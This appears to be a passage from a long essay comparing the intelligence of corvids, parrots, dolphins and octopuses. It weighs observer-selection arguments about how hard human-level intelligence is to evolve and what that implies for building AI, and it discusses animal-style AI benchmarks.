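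The structure is therefore better evidence that whales learn their songs from each other than that the songs mean anything. Even the inference about learning is uncertain, because city sizes and earthquakes also follow Zipf's law. The pattern does not require a large brain either. *Language-like efficiency and structure in house finch song* (Youngblood, 2024) had already found it in a small songbird, and Scientific American's *Birdsong follows a fundamental law of human language* reports that Arnon and Kirby's team has now found it in Bengalese finches. Ellen Garland, who co-wrote the humpback study, says in Hebrew University's *Whale Song Has Structure Similar to Human Language* (2025) that whale song "is not a language", and that it is an open question whether whales notice the units.

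To establish what a sound means to animals, researchers have to play it to them and test whether changing one feature predictably changes their response, as they have done with dolphins' signature whistles. Suzuki, Wheatcroft and Griesser (2016) did this with Japanese tits, a small songbird, in *Experimental evidence for compositional syntax in bird calls*. The birds scanned for danger when they heard one call and approached when they heard another. They did both when the two calls were played in the usual order, but rarely when the order was reversed. This is better evidence of combined meanings than any yet found in whales.

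### Building on earlier inventions

Sponge use in dolphins, bin opening in parrots and song in whales show that these animals have traditions, but not whether any of them has cumulative culture, in which later generations improve on what earlier ones passed down. Cumulative culture may matter a great deal for how general an animal's abilities can become.

The best evidence that animal traditions accumulate changes comes from crow tools and whale songs. Hunt and Gray argue that crows turned a simple strip of leaf into a better tool through a series of changes. Jelbert and colleagues consider that claim contentious, but they see robust evidence of cumulative change in the songs of birds and whales. *The Relevance of Ecological Transitions to Intelligence in Marine Mammals* reports that a whole humpback population shares a song and alters it during and between seasons by adding and dropping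 themes. National Geographic describes recordings of whales partway through such a change, joining old and new themes in an orderly way.

But a changed tradition does not necessarily work better than the old one. *Cultural revolutions reduce complexity in the songs of humpback whales* (Allen, Garland and colleagues, 2018) found that eastern Australian songs grew more complex for some years, then became simpler when the whales replaced the whole song with a new one. This looks more like changing fashion than improving technology. The cockatoos' local styles of opening bins are variations on one technique, and none is known to work better than the one before it. Octopuses are the least promising candidates for improving traditions over generations, because a mother usually dies around the time her eggs hatch and so cannot teach her young.

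Some improvement over generations may not require unusual intelligence. Sasaki and Biro (2017), in *Cumulative culture can emerge from collective intelligence in animal groups*, released homing pigeons in pairs and repeatedly replaced the more experienced bird with a new one. The routes became more direct over the generations, and later pairs did better than birds that always flew alone or with the same partner. A route can improve because each new bird brings small variations and the pair keeps those that shorten the journey, which is much easier than adding a new part to a tool.

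New Caledonian crows are the strongest candidates for having improved a technology over generations, but the evidence depends on reconstructing a history that nobody observed. Recording the outlines in the leaves at the same sites for long enough could provide a better test, because researchers might see a new design appear, spread from crow to crow and replace an older one that catches less food.

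## How far these animals are from human-level generality

Crows that improved their tools over many generations would still be far from human-level intelligence. Shulman and Bostrom use "human-level" for AI systems that match or exceed human performance in virtually every domain of interest. In his slides, Shulman describes AI as systems that can learn almost any task a human can, including scientific, economic and military ones. *Intrinsic negative feedback as a limiting factor* (Arold, 2021) defines human-like intelligence as whatever makes advanced, technology-based societies possible.

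To meet any of these definitions, an animal or machine would need to apply what it has learned to new domains, plan ahead, and reason about causes and abstract relations. It would also need open-ended language, which can express ideas nobody has expressed before, and the ability to build on the knowledge and technology of earlier generations.

The table below compares the animals on these abilities. "No evidence" means that none of the studies described so far shows the ability, sometimes because nobody has run a suitable test. In the "swapped cups" task, an experimenter hides food under one of two cups and then swaps them. According to *Macphail's Null Hypothesis of Vertebrate Intelligence*, only parrots and primates have conclusively passed this test. Dolphins, dogs, pigs and bears either failed or may have used simpler learned strategies.

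| Ability | Crows and other corvids | Parrots | Dolphins | Octopuses | Cuttlefish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transfer to new domains | Some: joined tools in a way unknown in the wild | Some: kea combined proportions with barriers and people's habits | Some: followed new instructions and copied new actions | Weak: relearned a puzzle after each change | Weak: applied a learned rule to new items |
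| Planning | Some: chose the right tool in advance, but the explanation is disputed | Weak: carried two tools when a task needed both | No evidence beyond waiting for a partner | No strict test | No strict test, but they wait for better food |
| Causal and abstract reasoning | Some: hidden objects and regular shapes, but probably not unseen causes | Some: same and different, proportions, swapped cups | Some: same and different, word order | No evidence | No evidence |
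| Open-ended language | No evidence | Spoken labels only | Understood instructions of up to five words but produced none | No evidence | No evidence |
| Cumulative knowledge and technology | Possible: leaf tools | Traditions, with no known improvement | Traditions, with no known improvement | No evidence | No evidence |

The entries for transfer may look stronger than they are, because nearly all the tests involve getting food by choosing or moving objects. Even a bird that does well on several of them has shown flexibility only within a fairly narrow range. People, by contrast, can learn chess, contract law and organic chemistry, none of which helped their ancestors survive.

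### A difference of kind or of degree

Charles Darwin wrote in 1871 that human minds differ from those of other animals in degree, not kind. Penn, Holyoak and Povinelli (2008) argued in *Darwin's mistake* that he was wrong. They accept that many animals can learn about relations they perceive, such as whether two objects look alike, but think only humans can reason systematically about relations between relations. For example, a young child can see that a bird is to its nest as a dog is to its doghouse. The two pairs look nothing alike, so the child has to notice that the bird and the dog play the same role. Penn and colleagues think this ability underlies much of what is distinctive about human language, culture and reasoning, including ideas about things we can't see, such as forces and other people's beliefs.

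Alex the parrot and Herman's dolphins passed tests of "same" and "different", but an animal could pass many such tests by judging how varied a display looks. One measure of variety is entropy, which is 0 bits for any number of identical icons and log<sub>2</sub> *n* bits for *n* icons that all differ. Sixteen different icons have an entropy of 4 bits, and two have 1 bit. An animal that relies on variety should therefore find "different" displays harder to recognise with two icons than with sixteen, but "same" displays equally easy with either number.

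Penn and colleagues cite an experiment in which two baboons showed this pattern. The baboons had learned to match one display of 16 icons to another according to whether the icons were all alike or all different. When the first display had only two icons, their accuracy on "different" trials fell to chance, while their accuracy on "same" trials did not change. Two people on the same task were hardly affected. This is good evidence about those baboons, but Alex worked with pairs of objects and had to name the category in which they matched. He might still have judged variety separately for colour, shape and so on, so his success doesn't settle the dispute.

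Suddendorf (2008) replied that the gap looks sharp because all our closest relatives, such as the Neanderthals, are extinct. If they were alive, psychologists might find a series of small differences. This is a strong objection to the idea of a sudden jump, but a crow is just as far from a human whether or not the species in between survived. Wasserman (2008), in *On possible discontinuities between human and nonhuman minds*, pointed out that nobody knows which experiences prepare children for relational thought, and that animals given the same preparation might do better.

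The way the human brain develops supports the view that the difference is one of degree. Arold describes the human brain as more or less a scaled-up primate brain, which reaches its size mainly because the fast growth of the fetal brain continues into infancy. In mice, giving a single gene, PAX6, a human-like pattern of activity was enough to produce a primate-like increase in the cells that become neurons. Similar changes could happen in other lineages.

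Penn and colleagues can accept all of this, because a small biological change can have a large effect on what a brain can do. *From Basic Affordances to Symbolic Thought* (2025) illustrates how with simulations. In one task, models had to work out how to use an unfamiliar coffee maker by analogy with a familiar one. They succeeded only if they could both represent relations among several things and map one set of relations onto another. Neither ability helped with this task without the other, so a series of small improvements could end in a sudden gain. But the researchers chose which abilities to give each model, so the result is weak evidence about real brains.

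The dispute matters less than it might seem to the question of how hard intelligence is to evolve. A new kind of reasoning could result from a fairly likely change, while even a simple increase in brain size could be very unlikely if the benefits of large brains rarely outweigh the drawbacks. In their response to critics, Penn and colleagues concluded that their hypothesis was closer to Darwin's views than to those of many of their contemporaries.

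### Do vertebrates differ at all?

In the 1980s the psychologist Euan Macphail proposed a more radical null hypothesis, quoted in *The Comparative Psychology of Intelligence*, that in intelligence there are "no differences, either qualitative or quantitative, among vertebrates" other than humans. He thought that all of them learn mainly by association. If a crow does better than a goldfish, it would be because the task suits the crow's senses, body or motivation. He made an exception for humans because he believed only they have a capacity for language.

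If Macphail was right, crows, parrots and dolphins have the same general intelligence as all other vertebrates, which they and humans inherited from an early fish. They would then not be independent origins of advanced cognition. The only independent evidence left in the table would come from octopuses and cuttlefish, which are not vertebrates, and that evidence is the weakest.

The hypothesis is hard to refute because a critic can blame any failure on the test, such as parrots' near-chance scores on tests designed for apes. Some evidence also supports it. Pigeons, which few people consider especially clever, learned to put pictures of one, two and three shapes in order and could then order pictures of up to nine shapes.

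*Macphail's Null Hypothesis of Vertebrate Intelligence* gives a good reason to doubt that unsuitable tests explain the differences. If they did, scores should differ most between distant relatives, because it is harder to design a test that suits both. But apes, crows and parrots can all keep track of an object hidden in a moving container, while lemurs and ring doves fail. The lemurs can follow an object that stays visible as it moves between hiding places, so they seem to cope with the basic task. Apes, crows and parrots can also infer that food must be in one cup after seeing that the other is empty, which rats, hamsters and tree shrews seem unable to do.

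Researchers have put more effort into finding tasks that suit apes, crows and parrots, which may account for part of this pattern. But it would be quite a coincidence if unsuitable tests had held back mainly the animals with fewer neurons. Macphail's full hypothesis is therefore probably false, although any single failure could still be due to an unsuitable test, as he warned.

### Could a crow's brain be scaled up?

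Shulman and Bostrom point out that an animal may solve the same problems as our ancestors did, but by methods that evolution could not extend to human-level intelligence. They compare this to chess programs, which beat every human at chess but use methods that can't easily be adapted to other tasks. The more we suspect that crow or octopus intelligence is limited in this way, the less we can learn from its separate evolution about how hard human-level intelligence is to evolve.

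AI Impacts' *Investigation into the relationship between neuron count and intelligence* describes a survey that bears on whether birds get as much out of each neuron as primates do. In the survey, 83 people read anonymised accounts of how four animals behave in the wild. The animals were a bird and a primate with similar numbers of neurons, and another bird and primate with about twice as many. On the whole, participants judged the second pair more intelligent, mainly because those animals used tools. They did not judge either birds or primates to be more intelligent. This fits the idea that extra neurons are about equally useful in both kinds of brain, but four species are too few to establish it, and tool use is a crude measure of intelligence.

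Comparisons among birds also suggest that ability increases with the number of neurons, at least over the range that exists. Vet Candy's *Why are some birds more intelligent than others?* reports on a study that estimated the number of neurons in the pallium for 111 species and compared it with more than 4,000 observations of new feeding techniques. Species with more of these neurons tended to be more innovative. But the human cortex has about eight times as many neurons as a macaw's pallium, and nobody knows what a bird with that many could do. If the pilot whale's neocortex really has more neurons than ours, even a mammal can have more than enough neurons for technology without developing it.

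The similar circuits in bird and mammal brains are also mildly encouraging. If the same three-stage arrangement evolved twice, using mostly different cells, it is probably useful for many tasks. But chickens and geckos have such circuits too, so the circuits alone can't explain why crows are cleverer than chickens. Similarly wired circuits may also learn in different ways, just as a chess program and a much more general program can run on the same computer.

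Octopus brains have no pallium to compare with ours, so there is much less evidence about them. The doubt about scaling is therefore greatest for octopuses, which would otherwise be the most informative of these animals.

### Why these lineages may have stopped short

If these brains could in principle be scaled up, something else must have prevented it. PsyPost's *Humans are the exception* reports that relative brain size levels off in the largest mammals, and that birds show a similar pattern. The researchers don't know whether this is because very large brains use too much energy.

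Birds that fly also have to stay light. A macaw weighs about a kilogram and has a 21 g brain. To have as many neurons in its pallium as a human has in the cortex, packed at the same density as now, it would need a brain of roughly 180 g. Bats may face a similar limit. According to Genetic Literacy Project's *The bigger the animal, the bigger its brain?* (2024), their brains shrank rapidly when they first evolved and have changed little in the 50 million years or so since. But weight can't be the whole explanation, because ostriches and the kakapo, a large parrot, lost the ability to fly and did not become unusually intelligent.

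Dolphins have no hands and live in water, where they cannot light fires. They can still use sponges as tools, but it is hard to see how they could work metal or build machines, however intelligent they became. Shulman and Bostrom note that whales and dolphins may be the only animals among their examples without body parts suited to using tools.

Octopuses have hardly any time to use what they learn. *Grow Smart and Die Young* (Piero Amodio and colleagues, 2019) argued that losing their shells both favoured intelligence in cephalopods and kept their lives short. Without shells, they could exploit new and demanding habitats but were more exposed to predators. By contrast, *Coevolution of relative brain size and life expectancy in parrots* (Smeele, Conde and colleagues, 2022) found from zoo records of 133,818 birds that parrots with larger brains for their body size tend to live longer. Scarlet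 macaws have a life expectancy of more than 35 years.

The cultural brain hypothesis is an attempt to explain all these cases with one model. It assumes that large brains use more energy but can hold more knowledge, which helps an animal survive. A larger brain therefore evolves only where an animal can learn enough to make up for the extra energy, for example by finding richer food. An animal can learn by itself or from others. Learning from others becomes the main way of learning only if animals can copy accurately, and relying on it heavily also requires many individuals with different knowledge to learn from.

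*Ecological not social factors explain brain size in cephalopods* (Basava, Bendixen and colleagues, 2026) tested the model's prediction for animals that learn alone. Across 79 species, cephalopods that live in shallow water or on the seafloor had larger brains, while measures of social life had no clear relation to brain size. This fits the prediction that rich, complicated habitats favour larger brains, but it is only a correlation, and Basava and colleagues acknowledge that other explanations could predict the same pattern.

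In simulations of the model, most conditions produced animals that learned mainly by themselves, and a smaller range produced animals that learned mainly from others. Only a narrow set of conditions led to a runaway process in which culture and brain size kept increasing each other. A letter published by Inference (2021) presents this process as the human path and suggests that cephalopods took nearly the opposite one. If so, there may be many ways to evolve an octopus's level of intelligence but very few to evolve ours. However, how common each outcome is in a simulation depends on the range of conditions the researchers chose, so we can't use it to estimate how often a planet would produce a species like humans.

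Arold suggests, more speculatively, that natural selection usually removes human-like intelligence because its emotional, social and environmental side effects do more harm than good. He doubts that such intelligence is too difficult to develop, since tool use, social learning and complex communication all occur in other animals. But he acknowledges that nobody can currently estimate how likely all the necessary traits are to come together in one species. If that is unlikely, it would be a simpler explanation.

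Most of these obstacles would not affect an AI designer. Computers don't have to fly, find food or survive predators, and engineers can copy what one system has learned into another. People can also build a system despite a harmful side effect that natural selection would eliminate. It would be more worrying for the designer if Penn and colleagues are right that human reasoning requires a special mechanism, or if the methods animals use stop improving beyond a certain size. Either problem would come from the design of intelligence itself rather than from an animal's circumstances.

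### AI took a different route

AI has acquired abilities in a very different order from animals. At the end of 2026, the best AI models write fluently and are extremely good at mathematics and programming, but developers did not first have to build a machine that could fly through a forest and find food as well as a crow. Moravec observed in the 1980s that it was easier to make computers do well on intelligence tests than to give them a small child's perception and movement skills.

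Researchers have begun to test AI models the way they test animals. *CheeseBench* (Bugaud, 2026) turned nine standard experiments with rats and mice into text. Each model saw a map made of typed characters, chose its moves and received rewards, but was not told the goal. The best of the 13 models was Claude Opus 4.7, which Anthropic has since surpassed. It succeeded in 86.7% of trials on average, counting its best result from three ways of drawing each map. Random moves succeeded in 38%, and Bugaud estimates that rodents would succeed in about 79%.

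The results varied greatly by task. In one maze, the model had to collect food from four of eight arms and keep track of where it had been. Claude Opus 4.7 always succeeded, compared with about 70% for rodents and at most 10% for the smaller open-weight models. In another task, rats learn to move to the other side of a box when they get a signal that a shock is coming. Rats do this about 70% of the time. Most of the leading models did it only 10% to 40% of the time, though one of the smaller models reached 95%.

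CheeseBench is better evidence that AI models can discover a goal from rewards than that they can do what a rat does, so we shouldn't conclude that AI has overtaken rats. Bugaud estimated the rodents' scores from published experiments that used different measures, and the leading models had only ten trials per task with each kind of map. In a water maze, a rat has to find a hidden platform, but the models' map marked it with a symbol. The models also didn't need to swim, smell or balance.

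Macphail's warning about unsuitable tests also applies to AI. One model's score ranged from 20% to 57% depending on details such as how many moves it chose at a time. *Bringing Comparative Cognition To Computers* (Voudouris and Schulz, 2025) argues that tests designed for humans can lead researchers to credit AI with abilities it lacks or miss abilities it has, and that the methods of animal psychology would help avoid both mistakes.

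AI models are also less like humans in everyday reasoning than their skill at mathematics might suggest. *CogGym* (2026) compared 50 models with people on 258 experiments about common sense. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement with people, the best models scored 0.59 on text experiments and 0.43 on video experiments, while two halves of the human participants scored above 0.9 when compared with each other. Larger and newer models did better, but progress has been slower on these experiments than in mathematics and coding. The scores measure similarity to human answers, so a model that reasoned better than people would also lose points. *Theory of Space* (2026), which tested how models explore unfamiliar surroundings, found that GPT-5.2 built noticeably better maps from text than from vision.

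Shulman suggested in his slides that there might be little warning from mouse-level or chimpanzee-level AI before human-level AI arrived. Instead, AI has passed most people in some abilities while remaining behind mice in others. Engineers therefore don't have to reach crow-level ability before they can move on to language and mathematics, and whether AI has reached the level of a crow depends on which ability is compared.

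This makes a hard step between crows and humans less worrying for AI designers. No lineage other than ours is known to have evolved open-ended language or mathematics, but engineers have built systems that are very good at both. Holyoak, one of the three who argued for a difference in kind, later co-wrote a paper on how analogical reasoning emerged in large language models without a separate mechanism designed for it. But these models learned from vast amounts of human writing, so they started with the language and accumulated knowledge that our ancestors had to develop. Their success is evidence about what engineers can build once humans exist, but only very weak evidence about how often evolution would get from crow-level to human-level intelligence.

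## What observer selection can still hide

Evolving human intelligence could still have required extraordinary luck, either in the step from crow-level to human intelligence or much earlier, in evolving what humans share with crows, dolphins and octopuses. If the early steps required such luck, anyone studying the history of their own planet would have benefited from it, and so would the other clever animals there. The observer selection effect would therefore hide this early luck, however many clever animals there were.

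### What happened before the split

Evolution in another lineage is free of the selection effect only after that lineage split from ours. Crows and humans share the same ancestors up to their split about 300 million years ago. Those ancestors had to survive and pass on whatever a human brain would later need, or we would not be here to study crows. After the split, our existence no longer depended on what the crow's ancestors did.

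A forum post, *The Octopus, the Dolphin and Us*, describes this as the difference between intelligence arising separately and arising independently. Gorillas are weak evidence, because we should expect any intelligent species to have intelligent close relatives. The post combines two better cases, octopuses and dolphins. Octopuses show that evolution can get from a wormlike ancestor to an octopus's intelligence fairly easily. The small mammal that dolphins and humans both descend from was probably less intelligent than an octopus, and evolution got from that mammal to a dolphin. So the whole path from worm to dolphin should be fairly easy.

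The post acknowledges that this puts intelligence on a single scale. Another problem is that the small mammal already had a cortex, which octopuses lack. If the cortex was an extraordinary fluke and dolphins couldn't have become clever without it, we couldn't tell that from octopuses. Crows provide some of the missing evidence, since they became clever without a layered cortex like ours.

*Paleontological Tests* (2007) denies that human-like intelligence is a convergent feature of evolution and argues that "independent" lineages are hardly independent. Its example is the eye. Animals with eyes share an ancestor whose lineage had already spent about 3.5 billion years evolving the chemistry of light detection, and they have been separate for only a small part of their history. The same is true of brains. If life began 3.8 billion years ago, the octopus line has been separate from ours for about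 15% of that time, the crow line for 8% and the dolphin line for 2.5%.

These percentages justify caution, but they don't measure how much of the difficulty came before the split. Nearly all the growth of large brains happened in the last 15%. What the first 85% supplied, and whether that was easy to evolve, matters much more than the percentages themselves.

### A small model

A simple model makes it clearer which kinds of luck the animals can rule out. Suppose that a fraction *f* of planets with life are favourable, meaning that they have everything that all the lineages on a planet need in common. On a favourable planet, ten outside lineages each have a chance *q* of evolving advanced cognition, and one lineage's success doesn't affect another's. On the other planets no lineage gets anywhere, including the one that would have led to observers. Three of the ten outside lineages on our planet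 have succeeded. (The three and the ten are only for illustration.)

Under SSA applied to civilisations, we treat Earth as a random draw from the planets that have one. All of those planets are favourable, so *f* drops out, and the probability of exactly three successes is

120 × *q*<sup>3</sup> × (1 − *q*)<sup>7</sup>

where 120 is the number of ways to pick three lineages from ten. The table compares this with the probability for a planet drawn from all those with life.

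| Favourable planets (*f*) | Chance per lineage (*q*) | Probability on a planet with a civilisation | Probability on any planet with life |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.3 | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| One in a million | 0.3 | 0.27 | 0.00000027 |
| All | One in a million | About 10<sup>−16</sup> | About 10<sup>−16</sup> |

The first two rows have the same probability in the third column, so an SSA reasoner can't infer from the animals that favourable planets are common. In the last row, each lineage needs its own one-in-a-million fluke, which makes three successes almost impossible, even on a planet with a civilisation. Even with a thousand lineages, the probability would be only about 2 in 10 billion. Convergence therefore rules out the hypothesis that each lineage separately needed extreme luck, but they could still have all depended on the same piece of luck.

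This result depends on the assumption that unfavourable planets never produce civilisations. Suppose each lineage there, including the one that could lead to observers, has a one-in-a-million chance of advanced cognition, and that the later step to a civilisation is equally likely everywhere. If *f* is one in a million, about 23% of civilisations are on favourable planets. The rest arose through a fluke in one lineage, and other lineages on their planets almost never evolve advanced cognition. The probability of three successes falls from 0.27 to about 0.06, which is mild evidence against an *f* that small. If *f* is one in a billion, the probability falls to about 0.00008, which is strong evidence. Observer selection can therefore hide the extreme rarity of favourable planets only if civilisations hardly ever arise on other planets.

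### A favourable planet

Shulman and Bostrom list physical laws, the arrangement of the planets and Earth's geology as background conditions that might be unusually good for intelligence. Readers of *The Octopus, the Dolphin and Us* suggested others. One proposed that regions crowded with stars have too many supernovas for life to last, while sparser regions lack the metals needed for industry. The same reader later cited an article that found supernovas would not prevent life even near the centre of the galaxy. Another reader thought it more plausible that few planets stay within the right temperature range for four billion years while their sun grows brighter.

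A steady climate would help an octopus as much as a human, so it belongs in *f*. Studying animals can't tell us how rare a steady climate is, but studying other planets could. Researchers writing in The Space Review propose using data from beyond the Solar System to find out how many planets have life, and how many of those have oxygen-producing photosynthesis. They also suggest that if some major steps in evolution happened only once, the cause may have been the environment rather than the improbability of the steps. If they are right, Earth's history is fairly typical of planets with life. This remains a hypothesis until astronomers can compare Earth with other planets that have life.

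### A lucky ancestor

The animals in this comparison also inherited neurons. Shulman and Bostrom wrote in 2012 that nervous systems had evolved only once and might therefore have been arbitrarily difficult to evolve. Some biologists now think that comb jellies, a group of gelatinous sea animals, evolved neurons separately. If so, comb jellies would be evidence of a second origin of neurons, just as octopuses are of large brains, and it would be hard to argue that neurons were an extraordinary fluke.

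Even if a trait evolved only once, that would be weak evidence that it is hard to evolve. *The Role of Evolution in Machine Intelligence* (2021) distinguishes between how strongly a niche (a way of making a living) selects for a trait and the niche's capacity, which affects how many lineages evolve the trait in parallel. If the first animals with neurons filled the available niches, later lineages may have had no chance to evolve neurons, however easy it was.

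Our planet could also have been lucky in the kind of nervous system that evolved first. Shulman and Bostrom describe a case in which nervous systems evolve quickly on most planets, but few of them can evolve further into something like a human brain. The first kind to appear takes over, so most planets are left with one that can't. The history of a planet that got a suitable kind would show nothing unusual, because its nervous system would have appeared no later than those elsewhere.

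The lucky feature might also be something nobody has noticed. Opsins and PAX6 existed long before camera eyes, and a biologist who saw only the wormlike ancestor might not have guessed what they would make possible. Some obscure gene or property of cells could likewise have made brains possible. This is hard to test until someone proposes a particular feature, which biologists could then look for in animals that branched off earlier, such as jellyfish.

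This kind of test can also be applied to an older step, the origin of the complex cells that make up all animals. *The Role of Evolution in Machine Intelligence* cites Nick Lane's argument that the merger of simpler cells that produced them was extremely unlikely. A reader of *The Octopus, the Dolphin and Us* objected that such mergers happened up to three times, producing the mitochondria that power our cells, the chloroplasts of plants and perhaps the cell nucleus. The chloroplast is the most useful evidence of the three, because humans could have evolved without one in their ancestry. But the cell that acquired the first chloroplast was already complex, so chloroplasts are good evidence that complex cells can merge with simpler ones, but much weaker evidence that complex cells evolve easily.

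### Did an asteroid make birds and mammals one data point?

Lineages can share luck even after they split, because a single event can affect all of them. The K–Pg extinction is the usual example. In forum debates, some people have pointed to charts of fossil EQs that seem to show little progress during the age of the dinosaurs and a rapid rise after the asteroid struck. They infer that large dinosaurs had been holding intelligence back. If they are right, ravens, elephants and humans all needed an impact severe enough to remove large dinosaurs but mild enough to spare small burrowing mammals. Ravens would then be little evidence that intelligence is easy to evolve, because their existence would have depended on the same luck as ours.

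The fossil evidence that the extinction led to relatively larger brains is weaker than the charts suggest. Relative brain size had already risen in small dinosaurs before birds evolved, and in several branches of birds it rose after the extinction because their bodies shrank. The largest increases in corvids and dolphins probably came more than 40 million years after the impact. The extinction may have made these increases possible, but it can't have been enough by itself.

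The most common reply in the debates was that such impacts aren't rare enough. Asteroids more than 10 km across hit the Earth about once every 250 to 500 million years. If impacts happen at random at that rate, the chance of at least one in 500 million years is between 63% and 86%. If only one in ten has the right effect, the chance is still about 10% to 18%. Some people think it also mattered that the impact happened in the northern spring and in a shallow sea. Requirements like these might make a suitable impact another ten or a hundred times rarer, but nowhere near 10<sup>1000</sup> times.

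It is risky to take such rates from Earth's own past, however. Ćirković (2007), in *Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem*, considers a catastrophe that strikes with probability *P* and that the ancestors of observers come through with probability *Q*. The share of observers who find it in their past is then

*PQ* / (1 − *P* + *PQ*)

If *P* is 0.5 and *Q* is 0.1, half of all planets suffer the catastrophe, but only about 9% of those with observers have it in their past. Observers who took their own history as typical would underestimate the risk by a factor of 5.5.

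The bias can also make useful catastrophes look more common than they are. If observers can evolve only after one, all of them will find one in their past, even if most planets never have one. Ćirković concludes that Earth's record can't show whether its catastrophes were typical, and that people who call the Earth exceptional on these grounds are mistaken too. He looks to other planetary systems for evidence. The nearby star Tau Ceti may have about ten times as much comet and asteroid material as the Solar System, so any Earth-like planet there has probably been hit much more often.

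If a suitable impact was essential, the model would count the chance of getting one as part of *f*, and *q* would be a lineage's chance of becoming intelligent afterwards. Crows and dolphins each had to become intelligent after the impact, and most other lineages did not, so the two would still be separate data points about *q*. But they would provide no evidence about how often planets get the right impact.

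### Did clever animals make each other clever?

Another argument for combining birds and mammals is that they may have driven each other's evolution. If animals need intelligence mainly to compete with other intelligent animals, its evolution in one lineage makes it more likely in others, which would violate the model's assumption that lineages succeed or fail independently. In the extreme case, the rise of our own lineage would have caused the rise of all the other intelligent ones, and every civilisation would find other intelligent animals on its planet even if the first step had been a fluke.

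One reply is that mammals compete with many kinds of animals, so it would be odd if only birds had responded by becoming cleverer. Animals also compete most closely with their own kind, and that competition would act separately in each lineage. The dates also help a little. Corvids probably had large brains about 20 million years ago, long before our ancestors had brains much larger than an ape's, so they can't have been responding to humans, though they could have been responding to monkeys or to mammals in general. Kea are harder to explain as a response to mammals, because New Zealand had almost no land mammals until people arrived, but kea may have inherited much of their ability from parrots that lived elsewhere.

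Octopuses share the sea with vertebrates, although people on both sides of the forum debate thought that living there made octopuses more independent. Ikegami and colleagues point out that cephalopods and vertebrates evolved jaws at about the same time, 423 to 407 million years ago, and that both later reduced their armour or shells. In an account from Hokkaido University (2026), Yasuhiro Iba, one of the researchers, says that these changes were essential for becoming huge, intelligent predators. If fish and marine reptiles drove cephalopods to give up their shells and rely on their brains, octopus intelligence depended partly on vertebrates, which any human observer must have among their ancestors.

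This makes octopuses slightly less independent of us than their ancient split suggests. They still have some value as evidence, because competition may have created an opportunity for intelligence to evolve, but it evolved in few lineages. Clams and snails faced many of the same predators and mostly kept their shells and simple nervous systems.

### What a clever Cretaceous octopus would change

The giant octopuses that Ikegami and colleagues describe lived between 100 and 72 million years ago, before the K–Pg asteroid struck. Strong evidence that they were intelligent would show that intelligence in at least one lineage did not depend on the impact.

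The evidence is not strong, because it consists of uneven wear on two jaws. Outside experts have mostly discussed other parts of the study. *Jaw fossils suggest a 60-foot octopus was the ‘kraken’ of the Cretaceous* (Tamisiea, 2026) quotes Christian Klug of the University of Zürich and Adiel Klompmaker of the University of Alabama Museums, but neither comments on intelligence. Klug found the largest size estimates "quite extreme", and Klompmaker wanted stomach contents or bite marks to confirm what the animals ate.

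These were also finned octopuses, while nearly all the octopuses tested for intelligence are finless. A clever finned species in the Cretaceous might have evolved its abilities separately and left no clever descendants. Such a species would show that an octopus could become intelligent without the extinction, but not that today's clever octopuses did.

There is better evidence that other soft-bodied cephalopods were thriving before the impact. *Squid Were on the Move Before the Chicxulub Impact* (Kornei, 2026) describes a study by Ikegami and others, who found four squid beaks about 67 million years old. They concluded that squid had already spread through much of the world's oceans and adapted to many habitats. This makes it less likely that squid could spread only after the impact killed other marine animals, but we can't learn anything about squid brains from beaks and their locations.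 The comparison between living coleoids and nautiluses is more relevant. If all coleoids inherited large brains from one ancestor, those brains evolved more than 200 million years ago, though confidence in that date is low.

If octopuses were already clever in the Cretaceous, that would also count against the idea that human-level intelligence is easy to evolve, because they would have spent at least 72 million years at something like their present level without going much further. That would strengthen the suspicion that their kind of intelligence doesn't scale up, or that their short lives prevent it from doing so. Observer selection could still hide just as much luck in Earth's conditions and in the evolution of the wormlike ancestor.

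### Why we see no second human-level species

Observer selection can also hide how easily something evolves. No species outside the human family has developed anything like our technology, which may look like evidence that doing so is very hard. The Conversation's *Evolution tells us we might be the only intelligent life* makes this argument by noting that Australia has had marsupial versions of wolves and moles, but "no marsupial humans". It treats traits that have evolved only once as probably unlikely to evolve.

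Shulman and Bostrom offer another explanation, which they call preemption. Humans have occupied the niche of the dominant tool-user and caused mass extinctions, and all other hominids are gone. If the first technological species usually prevents others from evolving, most civilisations will find no equals on their planet, even where technological species evolve easily.

Suppose that human-level species would arise about once every 50 million years if nothing stopped them, and that a planet could produce five. If the first species preempted the rest, every civilisation would be the first on its planet. Otherwise, only one in five would be the first, and the other four could find traces of a predecessor, provided that traces last that long. There has also been little time for a second species to appear since we did. If humans have existed for about a million years, the chance of another appearing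 in that time would be only about 2% at this rate, even if we had left every other animal alone.

So with preemption, a civilisation is almost certain to find itself alone, whether intelligence is easy or hard to evolve. Someone who thinks preemption is 50% likely would give our solitude a probability of about 0.6 if intelligence is easy (the average of 1 with preemption and 0.2 without) and about 1 if it is hard. Our solitude would then move even odds only to about 5 to 3 in favour of "hard". The real numbers are unknown, but the shift is modest unless one is confident that preemption doesn't happen.

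Preemption would fail if most intelligent species could not make technology. A planet could have several species of highly intelligent dolphins without any of them crowding out the rest. But most clever animals other than dolphins can handle tools, so more intelligent descendants of theirs might well be able to dominate their planet.

Preemption can't fully explain why we are the only species with human-level intelligence, either. People reached Australia only within the last 100,000 years or so, after marsupials had lived there for tens of millions of years. If human-level intelligence were very easy to evolve, some marsupial or crow should have evolved it long before us and preempted us. Our late arrival is therefore evidence against very easy evolution, but preemption still greatly weakens any argument that human-level intelligence must have been a fluke because only one species has it.

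### Which hidden luck would matter to AI designers

Some kinds of hidden luck should worry AI designers more than others. Shulman and Bostrom think that luck with geology or in avoiding meteor impacts is unlikely to correspond to a serious problem in designing AI. If only one planet in a trillion has a suitable climate, intelligence will be rare, but engineers on that planet won't find AI any harder to build. The same is true if intelligence depended on a lucky asteroid impact. If intelligence needs competition from other intelligent creatures, that is closer to a design problem, but programmers can make AI systems compete with each other.

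Observer selection could more plausibly hide luck in how neurons evolved. Shulman and Bostrom note that computer models of single neurons predict the behavior of real ones impressively well, but might still have small flaws that matter for intelligence. If real neurons did something subtle that took evolution extraordinary luck to find, engineers might leave it out without knowing. This worry is weaker now than it was in 2012, because today's AI models can write fluently and prove theorems using artificial neurons much simpler than living ones. Anything those artificial neurons leave out is evidently not needed for these abilities, though it might still matter for others, or for learning as efficiently as an animal does.

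An unknown feature of the wormlike ancestor would be harder to dismiss, because nobody knows what to look for. A programmer might never need it if it concerned how embryos grow brains, but engineers could struggle without it if it was a way of organising a brain that lets it keep improving as it gets larger. Shulman and Bostrom accept that engineers might run into dead ends like the ones they imagine for early nervous systems, but think people are better than evolution at abandoning an approach and trying another.

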